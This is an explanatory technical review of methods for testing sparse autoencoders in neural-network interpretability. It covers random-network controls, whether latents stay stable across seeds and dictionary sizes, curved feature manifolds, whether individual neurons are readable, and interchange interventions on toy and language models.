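*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high automated scores for autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but separate training runs produced different latents.

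### Controls for an eight-dimensional layer

Randomising the network works at any size and takes little compute on a small one. With a toy model that trains in seconds, an experimenter can analyse 100 random copies. If the trained network scores higher than nearly all of them, the inputs and the architecture alone are unlikely to explain the score.

If the scores tie, the autoencoder may still have found real features of the input. In the toy model with 32 features, even a random W turns each sparse input into a sum of a few of 32 fixed directions, so a good autoencoder might recover many of these directions although the network learned nothing. Training does change which features the layer represents. Bal's trained network dropped 10 of the 32, while a random one would normally keep them all at some strength. Comparing which features the autoencoder recovers from each network is therefore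 more useful than comparing how interpretable the latents look.

For the absolute-value network, random weights can produce the right variables before any training. If the network has one input x and two ReLU neurons with random weights centred on zero and no offsets, the two weights will have opposite signs half the time. When they do, the neurons hold the positive and negative parts of x. If the score only measures whether latents match those two parts, about half of the random copies will pass and p will be about 0.5. To show that training mattered, the score must also measure what the output layer does with the two parts.

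A frozen decoder can also be used as a control here, to test whether a score depends on learned directions. If the trained autoencoder does no better than this control on ablation or steering, its success there is not evidence that it found the right directions. The control will be hard to beat on reconstruction. The axis dictionary described earlier is in effect a frozen decoder, and with four active latents it explains about 90% of the variance of isotropic noise in eight dimensions.

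A control with a frozen encoder, whose random weights stay fixed, tests whether the autoencoder had to learn when its latents should fire. On a small layer, random weights are already a good start. Among 128 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.79 with it, compared with 0.09 in the Gemma experiment. Adjusting the threshold may be enough to make a random latent a fair detector. If a trained autoencoder misses fewer features and has fewer false alarms than this control, that is good evidence that training improved the encoder.

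The soft-frozen decoder is not a suitable control in eight dimensions if its limit stays at 0.8. About 46% of the time, at least one of 128 random directions starts close enough to a given feature to move exactly onto it within that limit. To reach the 0.90 threshold that Bal uses for recovery, a latent only has to start within 63 degrees of the feature, and at least one of 128 almost always does. The control could therefore recover every feature while staying within its limit, so matching its score would not be evidence that the trained directions are random.

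When the features are known, the experimenter should also score the correct dictionary. Its decoder directions are the columns of W, and its best code is found by searching over sets of latents. If a trained autoencoder beats it, the score depends on something other than recovering the features. The experimenter should choose the score before seeing the results. Patil and colleagues wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record of it before training the networks for their final test.

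## Do repeated runs find the same features, and what does agreement prove?

Researchers can also check a dictionary without known features or a random network by training the autoencoder again and looking for the same latents in the new dictionary. Conjecture argued in 2022 that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. This argument holds only if wrong dictionaries usually disagree, but on a small layer they often agree.

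### Matching the latents

Latent 5 in one run has no particular relation to latent 5 in another, so the researcher has to match the latents before comparing runs. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other and finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A simpler method is the average maximum cosine used earlier for known features. It also works for dictionaries of different sizes, by matching each latent in the smaller dictionary to the most similar one in the larger.

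The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0 and 10 degrees and the other at 5 and 90 degrees. The 5-degree latent is the nearest match for both latents in the first dictionary, so the average cosine is 0.996. One-to-one matching can use that latent only once, so it has to pair the 10-degree latent with the 90-degree one, at a cosine of 0.17, and the average drops to 0.58.

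*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It matches encoder and decoder directions separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar strict count, along with the average nearest cosine and the share of latents whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7. This paper ignores the sign of the cosine, which is risky on a layer with antipodal pairs.

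### An early test on a small transformer

When Conjecture first compared smaller and larger dictionaries on a language model, the results looked quite unlike those on synthetic data. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, repeated the comparison on a much smaller model, which had six layers and passed only 16 numbers per token from one layer to the next. They trained autoencoders on 64-dimensional activations inside its third layer. This time the results looked much more like those on synthetic data, which now had 512 planted features, eight times the number of dimensions.

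*A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* gives a very tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features for that layer, roughly 600 of them easy to label. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But in a random sample of 31 latents, the researchers marked six as definitely or possibly polysemantic. They suspected that the earlier mismatch came from not training the autoencoders for long enough.

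### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same data in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, two runs shared 30%.

Overlap tended to be higher for smaller models, and for smaller dictionaries on the same model. Longer training raised the overlap and a larger k lowered it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK ones. Many of the unshared latents had descriptions that predicted their firing well, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

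*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tracked individual latents across 96 TopK runs on GPT-2. About 52% of them reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents mattered less. Deleting them barely changed the reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

A synthetic test in the same paper suggests why some latents are unstable. The data had 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found roughly the same plane but different directions within it. A two-dimensional layer is itself a single plane, so seed dependence should be expected there.

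Agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure this agreement, and report an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK on language models. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports corresponding scores of 0.86 for ReLU autoencoders, 0.79 for TopK and 0.69 for Matryoshka on GPT-2 small, at an L0 of about 32 and the narrowest width. MP-SAE had the lowest score, 0.64, even though it explained 98% of the variance, more than any of those three. Good reconstruction therefore does not indicate that runs will agree, just as it did not indicate recovery.

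### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error usually fell when the smaller autoencoder had no latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the added one, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing that information. The error usually rose when it already had such a latent, because the reconstruction then contained the same information twice.

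Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to be combinations of them. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to break these latents into parts. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce one complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing a size that suits the task.

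Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption, that such features exist. Suppose there are M of them, ranked from most to least common, and feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs. They prove that a dictionary of m latents with a low enough error recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where the bracket adds up the frequencies of all the features ranked below m, and C depends on neither m nor M. Enlarging the dictionary shrinks the bracket, so more features qualify and none drop out. The proof assumes that the sparsity is set correctly and that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one. It also needs feature directions that are not too easy to confuse, and C grows as they become more so, which makes the guarantee weak on a small layer.

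The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep many of the latents of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a counterpart, at a cosine of 0.7 or more, in every one of the five larger dictionaries. For one of the models, Gemini Embedding 2, they also changed the seed:

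| Latents | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

Broad features sometimes disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "starts with a" still fired on the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39% of the words with each of the other three prefixes. With 131,072 latents, it fired on at least 93% of the words with each prefix. The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries a larger k, which suggests that the main cause was too strict a sparsity limit.

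### Using less training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders of the same size trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower at 5 million and very close to the reference from 25 million, but most latents did not match those of the reference. By the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B shared 2.2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

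Even at 5 million, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same counterpart for 66.6% of the BatchTopK latents, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.454. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts form before the directions settle. But part of the agreement may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs they print, both latents have the same number, such as latent 2782 in each dictionary. That would almost never happen by chance, so those runs probably started from the same random weights.

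Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for all its published Gemma Scope autoencoders. An earlier study had found matching features in the autoencoders for neighbouring layers, and that result probably depends on the shared seed.

### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure the share of matched latents or their number. Paulo and Belrose write that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow, and in the table from Peng and colleagues, the share of latents matched between seeds also falls. But the number of matched latents in that table rises from 470 to 17,856. A larger dictionary contains more latents that a second run would find again and also more that it would not. The 42% and the 54.5% at 32,768 latents also come from different networks, and only the 42% was calculated by requiring the encoders to match.

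The data-budget result doesn't contradict any of this. Two autoencoders can reconstruct equally well with different dictionaries, as the rotated rings on noise did.

Researchers disagree about what larger dictionaries contain. Leask and colleagues think that growth encourages latents to combine features. Peng and colleagues think the combinations come from having too few latents or too small a k, and break up when both are large enough. Their evidence for the break-up is weaker than their evidence for persistence. They decompose the latents of small dictionaries into those of the 131,072-latent dictionary, which they use as stand-ins for the true features. This can't show that the larger dictionary's latents are themselves indivisible.

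Latents that combine features can also pass a threshold of 0.7. The absorbed latent for "short" lies halfway between two perpendicular features, so it has a cosine of 0.707 with each and would count as a match for a pure latent of either one. A direction can therefore persist through every size while the mix of features in it changes substantially.

### Chance agreement in few dimensions

Take two autoencoders trained on the round noise described earlier, each with eight evenly spaced directions in a plane, and suppose that the two rings are rotated at random. Every latent then lies at the same angle from its nearest counterpart, anywhere from 0 to 22.5 degrees with equal probability. The average cosine is

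sin(π/8) / (π/8) = 0.974.

Even the worst rotation gives a cosine similarity of 0.924, so every latent counts as shared between every pair of runs, although the data has no features. One-to-one matching doesn't change this, because each latent has a different nearest counterpart. The strict rule doesn't change it either, because the encoder directions in that example are the same as the decoder directions.

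How high a score has to be therefore depends on the layer. The other rows of this table use random directions instead of even spacing:

| Dimensions | Latents in each dictionary | Average nearest cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.15 |

In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is strong evidence that two runs have found the same direction, but in eight dimensions, about 90% of the latents in one random dictionary would have a counterpart that close in another by chance.

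In two dimensions, it is better to compare the latents' angles directly. On round noise, a second ring of latents lands within 2 degrees of the first about 9% of the time, and the chance that five further independent runs all do so is about 1 in 180,000. If six runs on real activations put their latents at the same angles to within 2 degrees, something other than chance must be causing the agreement. The cause may only be the covariance, and repeating the six runs on the matched Gaussian noise described earlier would test this.

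Low agreement can also mislead. Two of Bal's 128-latent dictionaries could both contain all 22 features exactly but have no other latents in common. They would then share only 17% of their latents at a threshold strict enough to exclude chance matches. To check whether the disagreement matters, one can delete the unmatched latents and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did.

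### When every run makes the same mistake

Runs that agree well above chance may still all share a bias. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on smaller and larger samples converge on the same dictionary if the training objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its entries, and training finds it. Those conditions don't require the best dictionary to contain the network's features.

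The temperature layer has one dimension and therefore only two directions, so every run that reconstructs the data learns the same "warm" and "frost" latents, and agreement is perfect. The runs by Anders and colleagues that learned the diagonals also agreed closely with one another, but missed all four planted features. Song and colleagues found that agreement was a reliable proxy for recovery on their synthetic data, but that can hold only where the objective favours the true features.

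Changing the training data can expose a bias of this kind when more seeds can't, because the advantage of a combined latent depends on how often its features occur together. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text and found that 26 to 59% of the directions matched between them, compared with at most 15% for principal components. On a small layer, the experimenter can change the mixture by adding the single-property inputs recommended earlier. A latent that has the same direction before and after such a change is much less likely to be a product of the penalty.

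## What if the layer does not hold sparse directions?

Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions. A layer might instead represent each variable with its own neuron, use all its coordinates together as a dense code, or represent a continuous variable along a curve. In each case, training an autoencoder can still produce a sparse code, and runs with different seeds may even produce the same one.

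### Separate neurons and dense codes

If each of eight ReLU neurons represents one variable, the ideal dictionary is the eight axes, and its latents duplicate the neurons. The autoencoder cannot improve on the neurons, and it may merge variables that often occur together. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed to have such neurons, with layers that keep only the few strongest activations on each token. The neurons scored 0.866 for automated interpretability, and the researchers used them as ground truth for comparing feature-learning methods.

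In a simple dense code, three neurons that each equal +1 or −1 together store one of eight equally common categories. The possible activations are the corners of a cube. Eight latents, one pointing at each corner, reconstruct every activation exactly with a single active latent, whose value is √3, or about 1.73. Six latents along the positive and negative axes also reconstruct every activation exactly, but they need three active latents and a total activity of 3. Both the L1 penalty and a small k therefore favour the eight corner latents.

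The better description depends on what the later layers do. If they respond differently to each category, the corner latents are a reasonable description. If they use the three numbers separately, as colour, shape and size, each corner latent combines all three properties, as in "large red triangle". If they multiply the three numbers together, neither dictionary has a latent for the product, and even knowing two of the three coordinates gives no information about it.

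Each neuron here is positive for four unrelated categories without any superposition, the kind of case that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes.

### An angle stored on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, store angles. On a twelve-hour clock, hour n sits at 30n degrees, and a layer can store it as the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 9 and 5 means adding 270 and 150 degrees, which gives 420, the same as 60 degrees or 2 o'clock. A network can do this with the coordinates alone:

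cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found this method in a trained recurrent network. The last layer's values matched waves in the angle of the sum, with relative errors below 1% at the two frequencies reported. Networks usually store several such circles, which differ in how many times the numbers wrap around each one. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have seen similar features in large language models doing arithmetic.

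A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and eight latents, spaced 45 degrees apart, can encode the clock's circle. Four latents point at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock. The other four point halfway between two hours, so one fires on 1 and 2 o'clock, another on 4 and 5, and so on. The code explains 95.5% of the variance with one active latent, and every latent has an accurate label. But if we rotate the dictionary by 15 degrees, the scores stay the same and the groups become 12 and 1, 2 alone, 3 and 4, 5 alone, and so on. The network uses the angle, which no single latent represents, rather than either grouping.

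With twelve latents, the autoencoder could give each hour its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly. Someone reading that dictionary might conclude that the network looks up answers in a table, when it actually computes them by rotation.

### What trained autoencoders do with curves

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders, with an L1 penalty, on points from a circle in two dimensions. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fired on an arc. Narrower arcs kept lowering the loss slightly, and the circle could take up dozens of latents before the improvement stopped.

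Michaud and colleagues worried that a common curved feature could use up a dictionary's latents and leave none for rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. They left open whether this happens in real networks, and their experiments gave a reason to doubt it. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. Those four are probably the positive and negative directions of two axes. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance the more realistic case.

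The encoder's offset probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent needs a negative offset to fire only on a narrow arc, but no single offset works at every distance from the origin, because distant points activate too many latents and close ones too few. Without offsets, any even number of evenly spaced latents, if there are at least four, can reconstruct every point exactly, but the average L1 norm is always 4/π times the distance, so adding latents doesn't lower it. JumpReLU autoencoders, whose thresholds are also fixed, levelled off at the same point. TopK selects latents by their activations relative to one another, so its arcs keep the same width at every distance, and it may well continue dividing the circle where the other designs stop.

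Autoencoders also break up continuous variables in larger layers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can reuse one small group of latents at every point, as the cosine and sine axes would, or give separate latents to separate stretches. They tested TopK autoencoders on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. A small shared group worked best at about k = 4, and the representation became more fragmented or more redundant above or below that value.

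They then trained five sparse autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing a continuous concept took far more latents than the concept had dimensions. For days of the week, latents were selective for particular days. For calendar years, some latents fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others represented the decade. Plotting the activations along their principal components instead showed smooth shapes. Gradually moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect the model's computation.

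Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Decoder directions were a poor guide to which latents belonged to the same curve. Looking at which latents fired together and which rarely did worked better. This is easy to check on a small layer. If eight latents never fire together and their directions form a ring, a researcher should suspect that they represent an angle.

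### A 128-unit layer that computes physics

The networks Patil and colleagues studied take only a position x and a time t and output the solution of a differential equation at that point. Training penalises any failure to satisfy the equation. Each layer has 128 tanh units, but every unit is a smooth function of the same two numbers, so the activations lie on a surface of at most two dimensions. The surface curves, so it spans more than two directions. Its effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to those with little variance, was between 2.7 and 5.5 for all 12 equations.

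About 170 of the autoencoders' 512 latents were active at a typical point, and they left less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained. This close fit is not evidence of features, because there were 1.3 active latents for each unit in the layer and more than 30 for each effective dimension. Any evidence of features has to come from the other tests.

Patil and colleagues compared each latent's activity across space and time with physical quantities, such as the slope of the solution. They calculated these quantities from exact or separately computed solutions, because the network's output would match its last layer whether or not the network had learned the physics. Some latents matched closely, including one that followed the slope of the front in a travelling-front equation with a correlation of 0.98.

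The same analysis was run on comparison networks, which were either untrained or trained on other equations. For the heat equation, their latents matched the quantities as well as those of the network trained on that equation, because almost any network can represent such a smooth solution. Across six equations and 25 quantities, the best latent beat the 95th percentile of the comparison networks for 13 quantities. A linear probe, which predicts the quantity from a weighted sum of all 128 units, did so for 16.

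The clearest results come from the three unseen equations with registered predictions. One was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a shock. The probe explained 99% of the variance of the equation's diffusion term, compared with 15% at the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. The best single latent had a correlation of 0.68 with the size of that term, against a comparison figure of 0.52, and so explained about 47% of the variance in its size. The layer clearly holds the term, but spreads it over many latents.

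Removing a matched latent also had a local effect. On average, 48 to 49% of the change in the solution fell within the fifth of the domain where the matching quantity was largest, compared with 21 to 26% for unrelated latents with an equally large overall effect. A further prediction was that removing matched latents would do more damage to how well the solution satisfies the equation. This held weakly for one equation and was wrong for another. Patil and colleagues say they do not claim the latents are physical variables.

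Two other results are consistent with latents being patches on a surface. Matched decoder directions from different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries, yet each latent had a counterpart in the other run that was active in much the same places, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86. Also, a TopK dictionary with 64 latents, half the number of units in the layer, beat its comparison networks on as many quantities as the 512-latent dictionary did. These results give no evidence that the layer needs an overcomplete dictionary.

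A latent can be mislabeled because of a high correlation. In a network that failed to learn its equation, one latent had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the position relative to a fast-moving wave. But x ran only from −1 to 1 while 30t ran from 0 to 30, so x − 30t depended mostly on time. After Patil and colleagues accounted for time, the correlation was −0.04.

### Plots and components

For a layer with two or three dimensions, a researcher can start by plotting the activations and colouring each point by its input. An angle appears as a ring, and the pentagon's features appear as five rays. With eight dimensions, showing every pair of coordinates takes 28 plots, which is manageable, but a ring tilted across all eight axes may be hard to recognise. For the physics networks, a researcher can plot each unit's value over x and t, which takes 128 plots, a quarter of the number of latents.

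Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, so it can find the plane that contains a tilted ring. It cannot reliably separate two rings of the same size, because all four of their directions have equal variance and the method can return any mixture of them. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that principal components only loosely approximate the circles in modular-addition networks. The paper used the Fourier transform instead, which measures how strongly the layer's activations vary at each frequency as the input number increases. This works well, but only if the researcher already suspects that the variable is cyclic.

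Independent component analysis suits a layer that holds independent variables, and no more of them than it has dimensions, such as the square of activations in the experiment by Anders and colleagues. It can't pick out particular directions on a uniform ring, because the ring looks the same after any rotation. Neither kind of component analysis can return more than d directions, so neither can separate the pentagon's five features, and an autoencoder has a real advantage there.

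Patil and colleagues compared the methods by removing one component at a time from the last layer and measuring how much of the domain held 80% of the effect. The average was 18% for the autoencoder's latents, 36% for independent components and 50% for principal components. Because the last layer feeds the output linearly, the map of a component's effect is the map of its activity. The comparison therefore shows that sparse codes are more localised, which the sparsity penalty encourages. A component that changes steadily across the whole domain may better describe a variable such as time.

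Simple methods also compete well with sparse autoencoders in large models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, cites a finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

### Are neurons already readable?

The simplest method is to interpret individual neurons, which most researchers had given up on for language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they gave up too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons. The essay attributes most of the apparent mixing of meanings to neurons that start with one meaning and grow to cover related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which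 doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. In an image classifier retrained with a better architecture, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Even the famous cat-and-car neuron may have a single job, since Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review).

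*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fired in a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The 95% accuracy is the weaker evidence because the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's topic.

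Other groups report compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which searched for small groups of neurons that could account for a prediction, left many prompts unexplained.

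The most concrete objection concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more to someone tracing one prediction, who has to deal with all the neurons kept. The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out an expert that is always on. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps to about 18%.

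testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the descriptions need testing on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* quotes two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01%. These last objections are mostly about how much of a whole model anyone can explain. They leave open the narrower claim that a strongly firing neuron usually has a describable job, for which the evidence is fairly good.

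### Layers without preferred axes

That claim doesn't carry over to every small layer. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a unit whose value comes after a nonlinear function. The hidden layer of the toy model, h = Wx, has no such function. If R is any rotation, we can replace W with RW, and the output becomes

ReLU((RW)ᵀRWx + b) = ReLU(Wᵀx̃ + b), where x̃ = RᵀRWx = Wx.

The rotation cancels, so the network computes the same thing while every hidden coordinate changes. Reading those coordinates one at a time tells us about an arbitrary choice of axes. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) makes a similar distinction within language models. Linsefors expects the kind of compression found in superposition to occur in the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. If she is right, Goodfire's results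 and the toy model's pentagon can both be correct, because they describe different kinds of layer.

A small layer that applies a ReLU or tanh to each unit has meaningful axes, so it makes sense to read its neurons before training an autoencoder. The absolute-value network is easy to read because its two neurons are the computed variables. In modular addition, a single neuron gives only part of the answer. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron whose input, across every pair of numbers, almost perfectly matched a theoretical wave pattern of frequency 11. The neuron's plot shows which circle the network uses, but a wave passes through most of its values twice per cycle, so at least one more neuron is needed to determine the angle.

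## What evidence shows that a latent tracks a variable the network computes?

A latent can have a clear label and a stable direction even if the network never uses it. To show that it tracks a computed variable, an experimenter has to run several separate tests. Take the absolute-value network with one input, whose two neurons hold the positive and negative parts of x. If an autoencoder trained on this layer has a latent that stands for the positive part, the following should all be true:

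- On inputs that the experimenter did not use to choose the latent, it fires when x is positive and stays silent when x is not.
- Changing x from −3 to 3 turns the latent on. In a network with more inputs, changing the others has no effect on it.
- Changing the latent's value changes the output by as much as the same change in the positive part would.
- Rival directions in the same layer do worse on these tests.

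Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues similarly intervened on latents in their neutrino model only after those latents had passed checks for association and for nuisance variables. They tested each intervention on one particular downstream part of the model, because a part that estimates direction may not use a variable that another part depends on.

### Swapping a latent's value between two inputs

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but gives a latent the value it has on another input, the source. In the absolute-value network, suppose the base is x = −3, the source is x = 7, and the two latents point along the two neurons.

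1. Run the network on the source. The layer's activation is (7, 0), so the positive latent has the value 7.
2. Run the network on the base. The activation is (0, 3), the positive latent is 0 and the output is 3.
3. Set the positive latent to 7 and leave everything else alone. The activation becomes (7, 3).
4. Run the output layer on this altered activation. It returns 10.
5. Compare this with the claim. The positive part of the source plus the negative part of the base is 7 + 3 = 10, so the latent passes.

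A rival claim is that the latent holds the network's answer, |x|. If so, setting it to 7 should make the output 7. This swap can distinguish the two claims, but recording the latent on positive inputs can't, because x and |x| are equal there.

When the autoencoder reconstructs imperfectly, the edit should leave its error in place. If z is the latent's value and v its decoder direction, the altered activation is

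h′ = h + (z_source − z_base)v.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits robot-control models in this way, adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the altered reconstruction would also remove whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture, and that loss alone might change the output.

The activation (7, 3) never occurs naturally, because x cannot be positive and negative at once. This doesn't matter if the output layer only adds. If later layers are more complicated, their response to an impossible activation may not reflect how they ordinarily behave, so it helps to report separate results for swaps that produce activations the network could have.

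### Why a successful swap still needs random directions

A wrong direction can pass those natural-looking swaps more easily. For example, with base x = 2 and source x = 7, swapping the correct latent changes the activation from (2, 0) to (7, 0), and the output becomes 7. Replacing the base's component along the wrong, diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) with the source's adds 2.5 to each neuron, so the activation becomes (4.5, 2.5) and the output is again 7.

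The diagonal passes the test perfectly, although it does not represent the positive part of x. It measures the sum of the two neurons, which is the network's output, |x|. In the earlier pair, with base −3 and source 7, swapping along the diagonal gives neuron values of (2, 5) and an output of 7. If the diagonal represented the positive part, the output would be 10.

On a small layer, even swaps along random directions have some success. If δ is the difference between the source and base activations, a swap along a unit direction u adds u(u · δ) to the base activation. Averaged over all directions in d dimensions, this is δ/d. So when the output of later layers is linear in the activation, a random direction produces on average 1/d of the effect of swapping the whole activation. This fraction is 1/2 in two dimensions, 1/8 in eight, and 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

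Searching for the best latent makes the comparison harder still. When the inputs differ in only one feature and the output layer reads that feature along its own direction, as in Bal's network, the best of 128 random directions in eight dimensions typically produces about two thirds of the full effect. If the experimenter picked the best of 128 latents, the fair control is the best of 128 random directions, chosen the same way.

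A control also has to be able to change the model's output. *Sparse Transformer*, a language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer fire on any token, completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Removing 11 selected neurons cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth, while removing 11 random ones left it almost unchanged. But with so few neurons firing, 11 random ones will usually include none that were active. Removing neurons that were active on the same prompt would be a stronger control. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose control latents with similar firing rates for their removal tests.

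An ablation may have no effect even if the network uses the variable, because the variable may have a backup. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to produce 96% of the full model's probability for "mirror", yet removing them left 91% of it, evidently because other neurons supply the same answer.

### What firing patterns leave undetermined

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even careful records of when latents fire do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose, for example, that every recorded activation has the form (a, 0) and the output equals a. Later layers that turn an activation (a, b) into a, a + 5b or a − 5b would all fit the records perfectly. Adding the direction (0.8, 0.6) would raise the output by 0.8 in the first network, raise it by 3.8 in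 the second and lower it by 2.2 in the third.

This is a serious limitation in language models, where the activations from a few prompts span only a few of thousands of dimensions. An experimenter with an eight-dimensional layer can usually generate inputs whose activations span all eight, which removes this ambiguity. Correlated variables remain a problem. If p and q usually occur together and only q affects the output, a latent for p will predict the output well, but changing that latent will not change the output.

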